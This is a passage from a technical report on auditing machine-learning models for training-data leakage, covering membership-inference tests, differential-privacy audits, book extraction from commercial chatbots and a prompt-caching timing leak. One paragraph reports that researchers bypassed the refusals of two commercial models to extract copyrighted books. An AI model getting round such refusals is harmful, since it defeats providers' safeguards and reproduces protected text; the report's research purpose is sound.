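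The two sets usually differ in content, as old and new texts do, which statisticians call a distribution shift. Cebere and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mechanism that produces the same output whatever its training data, so its true ε is zero. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can still sort many of them correctly, and an auditor using the one-run formula would wrongly report leakage.

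To correct for the shift, the auditor estimates a propensity score π(*x*) for each record, which is the probability that a record with content *x* is a member, judged without the audited model. The auditor does this by training a separate classifier to tell the two sets apart. A score of 0.5 means that the content does not help identify whether the record is a member, while a score of 0.99 means that the content almost certainly identifies it as one. The classifier must not use the audited model's losses or internal values, because the auditor could then mistake real leakage for a difference in content.

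An attacker's total evidence about a record is the sum of two parts:

log-odds of membership = ln(π(*x*) / (1 − π(*x*))) + evidence from the model

Differential privacy limits only the second part, to at most ε. Cebere and colleagues offer two ways to remove the first.

The global correction subtracts the largest amount that content could contribute for any record. If all propensity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, this amount is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If half the records are members, 90 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 1.63 − 1.39 = 0.24. The correction is the same even if nearly all the scores are close to 0.5, so a few records with extreme scores can make the audit useless.

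The pointwise correction adjusts each guess separately. The auditor discards guesses at random, and more often when the content was revealing. In the version that Cebere and colleagues used for their experiments, the auditor keeps a guess about a record with score π with probability (1 − π)/π if the score is above 0.5, and π/(1 − π) if it is below. The auditor always keeps a guess when the score is 0.5, but on average keeps only one in four at 0.8 and about one in a hundred at 0.99. The auditor then counts the correct guesses that remain and compares the count with the limit for a one-run audit. Discarding guesses reduces the effective sample size.

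Both corrections depend on the propensity scores. If the auditor underestimates the shift, the bound may be too high, but overestimating it only makes the bound more cautious. Cebere and colleagues therefore re-estimated the scores on 600 resampled datasets and reported a value near the bottom of the resulting range. No test can certify that a propensity model is good enough, but a sceptic can refute it by building a classifier that separates the two sets better. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the propensity model and the audit data so that others can attempt this.

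### Results on images and text

Cebere and colleagues report their results as lower bounds on μ, an alternative to ε. A guarantee with a given μ means that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number came from, where both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. At μ = 0, an attacker can only guess. If the record is equally likely to be present or absent, the best test would be right about 63% of the time at μ = 0.67 and about 82% at μ = 1.86.

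The first test of the method used artificial data with a known μ of two thirds. As the shift increased, the uncorrected audit eventually overestimated the leakage. Both corrected bounds stayed below the true value, although the global correction soon became uninformative.

Cebere and colleagues needed synthetic photographs as non-members for CIFAR-10. Images from an existing generator looked realistic, but classifiers distinguished them from the real ones with an AUC of 0.915 to 0.975, which left too little overlap for an audit. They then built a generator that matched the real images more closely and audited four versions of an image classifier trained for 100 passes through the data. The ranges below come from four propensity models.

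| Version of the classifier | Parameters trained on CIFAR-10 | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with a new linear output layer | 20,500 | 0.029–0.083 |
| Pretrained, with a larger new network on top | 16.8 million | 0.587–0.652 |
| Pretrained, then retrained throughout | 66.9 million | 0.434–0.507 |
| Trained from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.576–0.622 |

The version with only 20,500 trainable parameters showed hardly any leakage, which fits the idea that models need capacity to memorise. The choice of propensity model made little difference to the pattern.

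For the text experiment, Cebere and colleagues further trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The members were 64-token passages from those articles, and the non-members were passages generated by another copy of GPT-2-small. The propensity models distinguished members from non-members only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, and 60% to 70% of the effective sample remained after the pointwise correction.

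| Passes through the training text | Corrected lower bound on μ | Uncorrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

Without the correction, the apparent leakage was two to four times as high. The corrected bound still rose with every round of training even though the two sets of passages stayed the same, so the increase almost certainly reflects memorisation.

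These are good results for a method that does not change training, but the conditions were favourable. Few providers of large language models repeat most of their text 150 times, and a model trained on a passage only once or twice will usually give a weaker signal. Cebere and colleagues write that third parties could use the method without privileged access. But their tests used the loss of each image and the perplexity of each passage, which is calculated from token probabilities, so an auditor who sees only generated text could not repeat them.

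The method also fails when the two sets have too little in common. An earlier study of the Pythia language models compared e-mails from Enron, which were in the training data, with e-mails from a collection used in spam research. Classifiers can tell the two collections apart with an AUC of about 0.98. An uncorrected audit would have reported strong leakage, but the corrected bound is zero. Cebere and colleagues prove that if two sets do not overlap at all, some models can leak without limit and no valid audit will detect the leakage.

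Official test sets are not always a reliable source of non-members either. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, one test set comes from the same cameras as the training set and is treated as drawn from the same distribution. Classifiers still distinguished that test set from the training set with an AUC of up to 0.847. The collection also contains bursts of nearly identical frames. If one frame is a member and the next is a non-member, the model responds similarly to both, so an audit may miss real memorisation.

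### Strings that anyone can generate

Some training data already contains strings that work much like canaries. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) points to cryptographic hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which are common in code repositories and on discussion sites. These strings are random but follow a known format, so an auditor can generate as many new ones as needed. A new string is almost certainly absent from the training data, and nothing in its content distinguishes it from a real one, so the auditor can recreate the effect of the coin toss after training has finished.

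For each real identifier, the auditor generates *c* − 1 alternatives and ranks all *c* strings by the model's score. The guess is correct if the real one comes first. Under pure differential privacy, the probability of this is at most

e<sup>ε</sup> / (*c* − 1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

With two candidates, this is the same as the one-run limit. With more candidates, a correct guess is less likely to be luck, so the same number of identifiers can prove a higher lower bound on ε. For example, 100 correct guesses out of 100 prove that ε is at least 3.5 with two candidates and at least 6.9 with 32. (Rossi and colleagues define ε by replacing one record with another, so their values are not directly comparable with those for adding or removing a record.) They tested the method on Pythia models they had trained further on 197 identifiers with differential privacy. Large candidate sets gave better bounds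 when ε was high, but smaller sets worked better when ε was low and the real string was hard to pick out.

Rossi and colleagues also used the identifiers to test whether a collection of documents was in the training data. They took 100 identifiers from each collection, generated 127 alternatives for each, and checked whether the real identifiers ranked unusually among the alternatives. On three Pythia models and OLMo, another model with public training data, the test detected every collection used in training, with p-values of 0.0031 or less. It gave no false positives on held-out collections, where the lowest p-value was 0.066.

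A positive result of this kind does not mean that an attacker could identify individual strings. On the largest Pythia model, the loss test for single identifiers from the forum network Stack Exchange had an AUC of 0.503, barely better than guessing. The combined test, using several scores and all 100 identifiers, still detected the collection with a p-value of 0.0001.

The generated strings have to match the real ones exactly in format. When Rossi and colleagues got details such as upper and lower case wrong, the test produced false positives. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to personal data. A model that retains a random hash has retained something it could not have inferred, but it may retain a medical note more easily or less easily than a hash.

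Website owners can prepare for a future audit by publishing random strings and keeping the unused alternatives secret. This does not help audit existing models, and Rossi and colleagues warn that web crawlers could learn to skip such strings.

### Auditing labels instead of whole records

It is often easy to produce one convincing synthetic field, even when a whole convincing record is difficult to produce. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Meta, that uses this when the sensitive part of a record is its label. The label is the answer the model learns to predict, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement.

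The provider trains the model on the original data. Afterwards, the auditor tosses a coin for each record to decide whether to show the attacker the true label or a substitute drawn from a second model's predictions. The attacker guesses which it is or abstains. If the substitutes are realistic, an attacker without the audited model is right half the time. With this baseline, the auditor can convert the number of correct guesses into a bound in much the same way as in a one-run audit. The second model can be an earlier version of the audited one, so the auditor doesn't have to train another.

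Kalemaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on advertising data from the company Criteo. The CIFAR-10 bounds were 0.43 to 0.90 for models trained with a label-privacy limit of ε = 1, and 2.13 to 2.53 for models with no such protection. On both datasets, the results were similar to those of a conventional membership test.

Like the comparison of old and new books, this method can overstate leakage. If the substitutes are unrealistic, the attacker can spot them without the model's help. Kalemaj and colleagues provide a correction based on how far the substitutes differ from real labels, but this distance is hard to measure. For Criteo, they trained the second model on the previous day's data and assumed that the difference was negligible. They suggest that third parties could run such audits, but the auditor needs the true labels, and only the provider is likely to have them for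 advertising clicks or diagnoses. The audit also measures only leakage of the label, not whether an attacker could detect that a person's record was in the data.

### What a null result means

The Criteo results show that a low bound can be hard to interpret. The audit gave bounds of 1.26 to 1.48 for models with a label-privacy limit of ε = 8, and 1.31 to 1.60 for models with no label privacy. An auditor who obtained 1.4 could not tell whether the provider had protected the labels. But at ε = 0.1 the bound was 0.06, so the test could distinguish very strong protection from none.

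*Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* (Bellet, 2025) states the general rule that membership attacks can disprove a claim of differential privacy but cannot prove one.

An audit can miss real leakage because it uses too few canaries. With 100 canaries, an auditor needs at least 59 correct guesses to get a bound above zero. If leakage is slight and the attack is right 55% of the time, the bound will be zero in about three out of four audits. With 1,000 canaries, the audit will detect the same leakage more than nine times out of ten.

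More canaries do not solve every problem. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three simple algorithms that have no privacy guarantee but can pass a one-run audit.

- One algorithm picks a single record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns about one canary and nothing about the rest, and one correct guess proves nothing.
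- Another publishes the entire dataset, but only on rare occasions. A single run will most likely miss the disaster.
- A third takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing useful about any single entry.

The last example is an extreme form of the interference between canaries that Even and colleagues describe. Keinan and colleagues find that interference also limits one-run audits of the standard method for private training. In principle, the multi-run protocol has no such blind spots, given the right datasets and enough runs. One-run audits measure something closer to the exposure of an average record in a typical run. This is a serious weakness under the EDPB's standard for anonymity, which a low average risk is not enough to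 meet.

An auditor can make a null result more informative by running the same test on a model known to leak, such as a copy trained for too long on the same canaries. If the test detects leakage in that model but not in the audited one, the null result is some evidence that the audited model leaks less. If it detects leakage in neither, the test was too weak. The audit report should also give the highest bound the test could have produced, so that readers don't mistake a perfect score on 100 canaries for a measurement of the true ε.

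Confirming a guarantee of differential privacy requires checking the training itself. Bellet describes a cryptographic method that lets a provider prove it carried out private training correctly, without revealing the model or the data. As of early 2025, the method was practical for models with up to about 10,000 parameters.

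## What queries alone can reveal

Most AI services return only text to an auditor with an ordinary account. This text can prove that a model has memorised particular passages, but it reveals little about how much the model leaks about a typical record. Some services also return token probabilities, which let the auditor score any record, including those the model would never reproduce.

### Asking for memorised passages

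*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extraction tests on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, respectively.

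These percentages count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The researchers did not know what the four companies had trained on, so they had to use the matches to prove both that the text was in the training data and that the model had memorised it. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation when a model produces hundreds of consecutive words of a novel from its first line.

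The figures are close to a worst case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and they mainly reported the best run for each book. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Copies and quotations of a bestseller appear all over the web, while a private person's address may appear once. The study shows that commercial models can store long texts and reproduce them on request, but it does not show how often they would release personal data.

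A phone number is too short for the same proof, so the auditor needs a control group. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google study, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) count the canaries from the training data that a model completes correctly, then subtract the number of unseen canaries it completes correctly. The same subtraction works for real records. Suppose a model gives the right e-mail address for 40 of 1,000 people in its training data and for 30 of 1,000 similar people outside it. About 30 of the 40 addresses were probably guessable from the name and employer, and about 10 are evidence of memorisation.

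### Testing a collection one token at a time

Models cannot reproduce most of their training data verbatim, but weaker traces of it may remain. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that looks for such traces across a whole collection of documents and needs only one token of output per request.

The auditor picks a position in a document and asks the model for the next token twice, first with only the document's text up to that position, then with extracts from three similar documents in the same collection placed before that text. The extracts tend to help the model predict the token if the collection is new to it, because they show the usual vocabulary and format, but they tend to interfere with recall if the model has memorised the document.

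The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In an example Lau and colleagues give from a small Pythia model, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11 in a patent text from the training data, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, the extracts corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change, so testing every token would waste most of the requests. Lau and colleagues test 16 positions per document, chosen from the tokens shared by the document and the extracts. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 requests.

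On 11 open models with known training data, the test distinguished collections used in training from other collections with an AUC of 0.952. Earlier text-only methods reached 0.56 to 0.73, and the simple loss test, which needs token probabilities, reached 0.585. However, the unseen collections were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in content may explain part of the result. Lau and colleagues reply that such differences would hardly make relevant extracts harm the models' predictions. This is reasonable, but an extract can make a prediction wrong only if the prediction was right without it, so a collection that is easier to predict may also score higher.

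The test did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered in a conversational voice instead of continuing the document, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued the text, but collections they had very likely trained on scored about the same as material from 2026. Lau and colleagues suspect that the models have become too capable for the test, because the extracts can change very little if a model already predicts nearly every token correctly.

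### When only synthetic data is released

Some organisations release a model's output but not the model. A hospital might train a model on patient records, use it to generate artificial records, and share only those with researchers. In June 2026, two Google teams presented audits for such cases. Both test the released data without needing access to the model, but they require the owner's cooperation.

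*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the owner splits the records at random and generates synthetic data from only one half. The auditor then searches the synthetic data for details that belong to a single person in the records, such as an account number. Some of these details will match people in the held-out half, whose records the generator never received. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures.

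Phantoms were common. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model on financial documents containing fictitious personal details. The synthetic documents contained 763 matches, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. Since the halves were about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 would probably have appeared anyway, which leaves about 220 as the effect of training.

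The random split serves the same purpose as the coin tosses in a one-run audit, so the probability that a match comes from the training half is again at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>). The training half supplied 64% of the observed matches, with a lower limit of 59% at 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. When the team trained the model with differential privacy at ε = 10, there were only 26 matches, 15 from the training half and 11 from the other, and the test found no significant leakage.

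Amin and colleagues also had a Gemini model rewrite records one by one, telling it to leave out personal information and not copy sentences. In one dataset, 116 of the 121 personal details that survived came from records the model had rewritten, and 5 came from held-out records. In a set of newspaper comments, similarity of meaning alone distinguished the rewritten comments from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.93. The model received these records as input, not as training data, so the leak is in the released dataset, not in the model's weights.

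Mitchell and colleagues look for subtler traces of training data in a model's output. They fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters on e-mails from the energy company Enron, along with 3,000 canaries repeated ten times each, and had it generate 100,000 synthetic e-mails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic e-mails and checked whether this model assigned higher probabilities to the 3,000 canaries than to 3,000 similar ones left out of the original training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the audit identified 32.7% of the most detectable type of canary. An earlier method based on pairs of adjacent tokens identified 1.5%.

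The audit found far fewer canaries when each appeared three times instead of ten, and less than 3% of any type at three repetitions. Attacks on the fine-tuned model were much stronger than attacks on its synthetic data, so releasing only the data gives an organisation some protection.

### From token probabilities to a membership score

If a service returns the probability of each token in a text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can compute the log-likelihood of a whole record *x*:

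log P(*x*) = log p(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + log p(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) + log p(*x*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) + …

The loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the model assigned the record a higher probability.

A model may find a record unsurprising because it trained on it, or because anyone could have predicted the text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that most raw scores cannot reliably distinguish easy non-members from difficult members. The usual remedy is to calibrate the score against a reference model that did not train on the record:

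score(*x*) = log P<sub>audited</sub>(*x*) − log P<sub>reference</sub>(*x*)

Take two invented records of 20 tokens each.

| Record | Audited model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient note | −30 | −42 | 12 |
| A sentence from a standard consent form | −18 | −18.5 | 0.5 |

The consent form has a lower loss than the patient note under the audited model, but its loss is almost as low under the reference model, so the low loss is not evidence of membership. The patient note is e<sup>12</sup>, or about 160,000, times as likely under the audited model as under the reference model.

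A note can score 12 even if the audited model never trained on it. A model trained on thousands of other patient notes will assign every patient note a higher likelihood than the reference model does. The auditor therefore has to score patient notes known not to be in the training data. A score of 12 means little if those notes typically score 10, but if only one in a thousand scores 12 or more, the auditor can flag the note at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

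### Choosing a reference model

The ideal reference model would be identical to the audited one except that it never saw the record. When a company fine-tuned a public model on private data, the original public model is a convenient approximation, which Mitchell and colleagues use. For a model trained from scratch, the auditor may have to train reference models.

The best-known method of this kind is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. As *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) describes it, the auditor typically trains half of the reference models with the record and half without it. The auditor then fits a bell curve to each group's scores and compares how likely the audited model's score is under each curve. Suppose the record's loss averages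 2.0 in models trained with it and 3.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. If the audited model's loss is 2.2, that loss is about 28 times as likely if the model was trained on the record as if it was not.

LiRA requires a lot of computation. Jebreel and colleagues say it needs 32 to 256 additional models, while a newer method called RMIA, which also compares the record with other records from the same population, needs one to four. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), auditors can reduce LiRA's computation by training only models without the record, but this weakens the signal.

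The results may also be less dependable than they look. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA lost much of its advantage against image classifiers and other models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. At the strictest thresholds, it also flagged different records from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of records was more stable. An auditor can therefore use LiRA to find the kinds of record most at risk, but should be cautious about concluding from a single run that a particular record was in the training data.

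Very few outside auditors could train even one faithful reference model for a large commercial language model, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to divide the audited model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well. In the comparison by Lau and colleagues, this raised the AUC for whole collections from 0.585 to 0.759. In *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) instead rescale the audited model's own probabilities, which requires no second model.

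### Combining evidence from many passages

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine several scores of this kind in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*. Their method, which is grey-box although they call it black-box, has five steps.

1. The auditor splits each document into passages and computes several scores for each passage, such as its average loss and the average log-probability of its least predictable tokens. If the audited model is a fine-tuned version of an available one, the original model serves as a reference.
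2. A simple statistical model, fitted to documents whose membership the auditor already knows, combines these scores into one.
3. The auditor converts each passage's combined score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of non-member passages that score at least as high.
4. The auditor averages cot(π*p*) over the passages. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum and a p-value of 0.001 adds about 318, so one revealing passage can decide the result for a long document.
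5. The auditor compares the document's result with those of held-out non-members to get a p-value for the whole document.

The last step limits how strong the evidence against a single document can be. With 99 held-out non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

Niu and colleagues tested the method on copyrighted books, scientific papers, synthetic educational text, and medical questions and answers. For the last three, the table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%. The simple score is the average loss for the scientific papers, and the difference between the fine-tuned and original models for the educational and medical text.

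| Documents | Audited model | Simple score | Combined method | AUC of combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers used in the original training | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 4.2% | 15.6% | 0.755 |
| Synthetic educational text, seen ten times in fine-tuning | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 9.9% | 15.2% | 0.848 |
| Medical questions and answers, seen twice in fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1.5% | 53.5% | 0.970 |

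The medical result is the most worrying for privacy because companies often fine-tune models on this kind of private data. It also shows the limits of using a single reference model. The difference between the two log-likelihoods had a respectable AUC of 0.76 on the medical records but found almost no members at the strict threshold, so an auditor who relied on it would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

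Showing that a collection contained members was easier than identifying them. When half of the scientific papers in a collection were members, the test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But when Niu and colleagues required a list of members with at most 10% wrong entries on average, the method identified fewer than 10% of the true members among the papers. It identified about 75% of those among the medical records.

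An outsider would struggle to repeat this on a commercial model. The method needs some documents with known membership, which the provider may have to supply, and non-members that closely resemble the documents under test. In one check, Niu and colleagues used too many long answers as non-members for the medical records, and in collections with few members, more than 10% of the documents the method named as members were not members.

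### How a live service limits these tests

The most serious obstacle is that many services withhold token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues got none from the four services they tested, and Lau and colleagues report that major providers increasingly restrict or disable them. An auditor can estimate a token's probability by asking for the next token many times and counting, but this is inefficient. If each token needs 1,000 samples, a 500-token record takes 500,000 requests with an average input of about 250 tokens. At $10 per million tokens and one sample per request, this costs about $1,250, compared with half a cent if the service returns the probabilities directly. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, one record would take almost six days.

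Text-only tests avoid this cost but depend on other features of the service. The test by Lau and colleagues works only if the customer can write the beginning of the model's reply, and some providers have removed this option from their newer models. A provider could also defeat the test by slightly altering the outputs.

Most services choose tokens partly at random, so a single attempt at extraction can easily miss a memorised passage. If a model produces the passage in 1% of attempts, an auditor has only a 63% chance of seeing it in 100 attempts and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, but some services do not allow that setting. Lau and colleagues could query Kimi-k2.6 only at a temperature of 0.6, which added noise to a test that depends on the model's top choice. Providers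 also change their models over time, so Ahmed and colleagues kept their experiments within about a month.

Filters and refusals can make a model look safer than it is, because they hide memorized text without removing it from the weights. Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of the two models that had refused, and one of those models then reproduced four books almost completely.

Standard extraction tests also often find nothing in models trained to behave as chat assistants, because assistants tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it. But Lau and colleagues compared several open models before and after such training and found that their own test usually worked just as well afterwards. The largest decline was in OLMo 7B, where the AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

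### A leak found by timing alone

A service can leak private information even if it returns no revealing text or probabilities. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured response times and found a leak of information about users' recent prompts, not the model's training data.

Many services temporarily store, or cache, their processing of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way, which makes the second response faster. If all customers share one cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

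Gu and colleagues tested for caches shared between accounts, using prompts of 5,000 random letters. One account sent a prompt, and a second account sent another with the same first 95%. They timed 250 such attempts and compared them with 250 entirely new prompts. Nobody else would have sent these strings, so the auditors knew which prompts could be in the cache without any help from the provider. Auditors of training data rarely have such a clean comparison.

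In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers and detected caching at 8. Seven of those 8 shared a cache among all customers for at least one model, including OpenAI for a model that converts text into numerical representations. Each test of a chat model cost at most $8.44.

The practical risk was limited. An attacker could check a guess about the beginning of a prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token. They considered reconstruction more feasible for standard forms in which only a few personal details vary. Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak between users, and at least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them.

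## What weights, gradients and internal states add

An auditor with a model's weights can compute the loss on any record without the obstacles of a live service. Researchers disagree about whether the weights also reveal anything about membership that the loss does not.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that the best possible membership test needs only the loss. They call access to the loss black-box, but this report calls it grey-box. Their argument does not cover services that return only text, because those services do not return the loss.

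The argument rests on an assumption about training. Because training is partly random, the same data can produce many different sets of weights θ. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of each set depends only on its total loss over the training records:

P(θ | training data) ∝ exp(−total training loss of θ / *T*)

The "temperature" *T* describes how random the training is. Now suppose that the auditor knows every training record except one, *z*. Adding *z* to the training data multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−loss of θ on *z* / *T*) and a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. When the auditor compares the case with *z* to the case without it, everything else about θ cancels out:

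log-odds of membership = (τ(*z*) − loss on *z*) / *T* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability of membership before the test, and τ(*z*) is roughly the typical loss on *z* among models that did not train on it, which auditors estimate with reference models. If the typical loss is 3.0, the audited model's loss is 2.2 and *T* is 0.4, the evidence is (3.0 − 2.2)/0.4 = 2, which raises an even chance of membership to 88%. If *T* is 0.8, the Figure rises only to 73%, so more randomness in training gives the record more protection. The weights affect the result only through the loss, even when the auditor does not know the other training records and has to average over the possibilities.

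The result seemed to explain why attacks using model internals had been disappointing. A 2018 attack, for example, fed activations and gradients into a second classifier but did little better than a test based on the loss.

### Why the argument fails for ordinary training

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random batch of records, moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that the 2019 assumption fits a special version of SGD, with carefully designed noise and steps that shrink towards zero. In ordinary SGD, the noise comes from the choice of batch and the steps do not shrink to zero.

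This changes which weights are likely. Under the 2019 assumption, the final weights stray furthest in directions where the loss rises slowly. In SGD, the noise is stronger in steep directions, which roughly evens out the spread. Two sets of weights with the same training loss can therefore have different probabilities, so an auditor can learn something from where the weights lie.

A toy model with a single weight shows what an auditor gains from seeing the weight. Suppose training sets the weight to 5, the average of the training values 2, 4 and 9. Each value pulls the weight towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the weight, so 2 and 4 pull it down with a combined force of 3 + 1 = 4, and 9 pulls it up with a force of 4. An auditor who knows about 2 and 4 and suspects that 9 was also used can see that the forces balance only if 9 is included. Without 9, training would have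 set the weight to 3. The simple low-loss test would have been misleading here because 9 has the highest loss of the three.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

Suri and colleagues derive a test for neural networks that works in a similar way.

1. The auditor computes the gradient of the loss on the suspected record at the final weights.
2. The auditor multiplies it by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around those weights. The result, *v*, shows how strongly and along which direction the record influences the weights.
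3. The auditor does the same for the average gradient of all the other training records, which gives *u*.
4. The auditor combines these with the loss on the record:

score ≈ loss / (1 + *b*) − (1/η) × (‖*v*‖² / *n* + 2 *u* · *v*)

In this formula, η is the learning rate (the step size), *b* is the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over) and *n* is the number of training records. If the record was in the training data, *u* tends to point the opposite way from *v*, like the balancing forces in the toy model, which raises the score. The complete formula has two more terms, which made almost no difference in the experiments.

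The two terms in brackets identify far more members together than separately. On one set of purchase records, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using only the first term identified 0.09% of members and using only the second identified 0.7%. Using both identified 16.7%, and adding the loss raised this to 19%.

Suri and colleagues compared the inverse-Hessian attack, which used no reference models, with the simple loss test and with LiRA, which used 127. The table shows the AUC, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

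| Task | Loss test | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records, 100 categories | 0.531; 0% | 0.644; 0.98% | 0.703; 7.52% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.500; 0.09% | 0.568; 0.63% | 0.542; 0.51% |
| Photographs of clothing, 10 categories | 0.507; 0.10% | 0.578; 0.63% | 0.594; 0.89% |

The gain was large on the purchase records and small on the clothing, but LiRA did slightly better on the digits. The digit result fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues had set up that task to match the theory's assumptions especially well.

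Some of the gain may come from knowledge of the other training records, which LiRA did not use. Suri and colleagues tested this by giving two loss-based attacks the same knowledge on a smaller set of purchase records. The better one reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the inverse-Hessian attack, and the researchers attribute the difference to the weights. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge, so the two loss-based attacks probably made poor use of it, and the weights could contribute less than that difference.

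The attack also flagged different members than LiRA did. In a sample of 500 members, at a false-positive rate of about 30%, each test flagged roughly 65%, but their results matched for only 44%. An auditor who can run both will therefore identify exposed records that either test alone would miss.

The method is far from practical for large models. The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix was just as accurate, but it took 85 seconds per record on a network with only about 20,000 parameters. The derivation also assumes that removing one record hardly changes the shape of the loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold unless the record is an outlier, but auditors often worry most about people with unusual records.

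Suri and colleagues therefore refute the general claim that the loss is always enough, but they say the size of the advantage is still unclear. Their experiments do not show that gradients would improve a membership test on a large language model. For such models, the surest benefit of having the weights is still that an auditor can compute the exact loss on any record, using a version of the model that does not change.

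### Audits of private training

DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, changes ordinary SGD by limiting the length of each record's gradient, so that no record can move the weights far in one step, and by adding random noise to every step. The usual proof adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to get a bound, ε, that holds even against an attacker who sees the model after each step. Customers see at most the finished model, so the proved ε may overstate what they could learn.

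Modi and colleagues classify audits of DP-SGD by what the auditor sees and what the auditor may alter. The auditor sees either every intermediate version of the model (full state) or only the final one (hidden state). In an input-space audit, the auditor adds a canary, such as a blank image, to the data. In a gradient-space audit, the auditor sets the canary's gradient directly, for example so that it affects only one weight, and later checks how far that weight moved. If a provider computes its own gradients and publishes no intermediate versions, attackers can use only the hidden-state, input-space approach.

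Audits in which the auditor controls the gradients have reported ε within about 30% of the proved limit, so the limit is not very loose against the strongest attackers. The gap is usually wider when the auditor has less power. In the table below, all the audits with 2,000 or 10,000 canaries use a single training run.

| Audit | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|
| Modi and colleagues: blank image, 1,000 models, with statistical shortcuts | 10 | 4.01 |
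| The same models, without the shortcuts | 10 | 0.13–1.16 |
| Liu and Xiong: 2,000 random canaries | 8 | 3.06 |
| Liu and Xiong: 10,000 random canaries | 8 | 3.78 |
| Liu and Xiong: 2,000 ordinary photographs as canaries | 8 | 0.19 |

In an August 2026 study, Modi and colleagues trained 500 models on handwritten digits with the canary and 500 without it. Their headline figure relies on two common shortcuts. One is to choose the threshold and calculate the bound on the same models, which can inflate the result. The other is to assume that the test's error rates follow the curve that two overlapping normal distributions would produce, so that a single measured point determines the whole curve. They prove that this assumption can fail when training uses random batches or the auditor sees only the final model. They disclose both shortcuts and also report the stricter results, which vary with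 the share of models used to choose the threshold.

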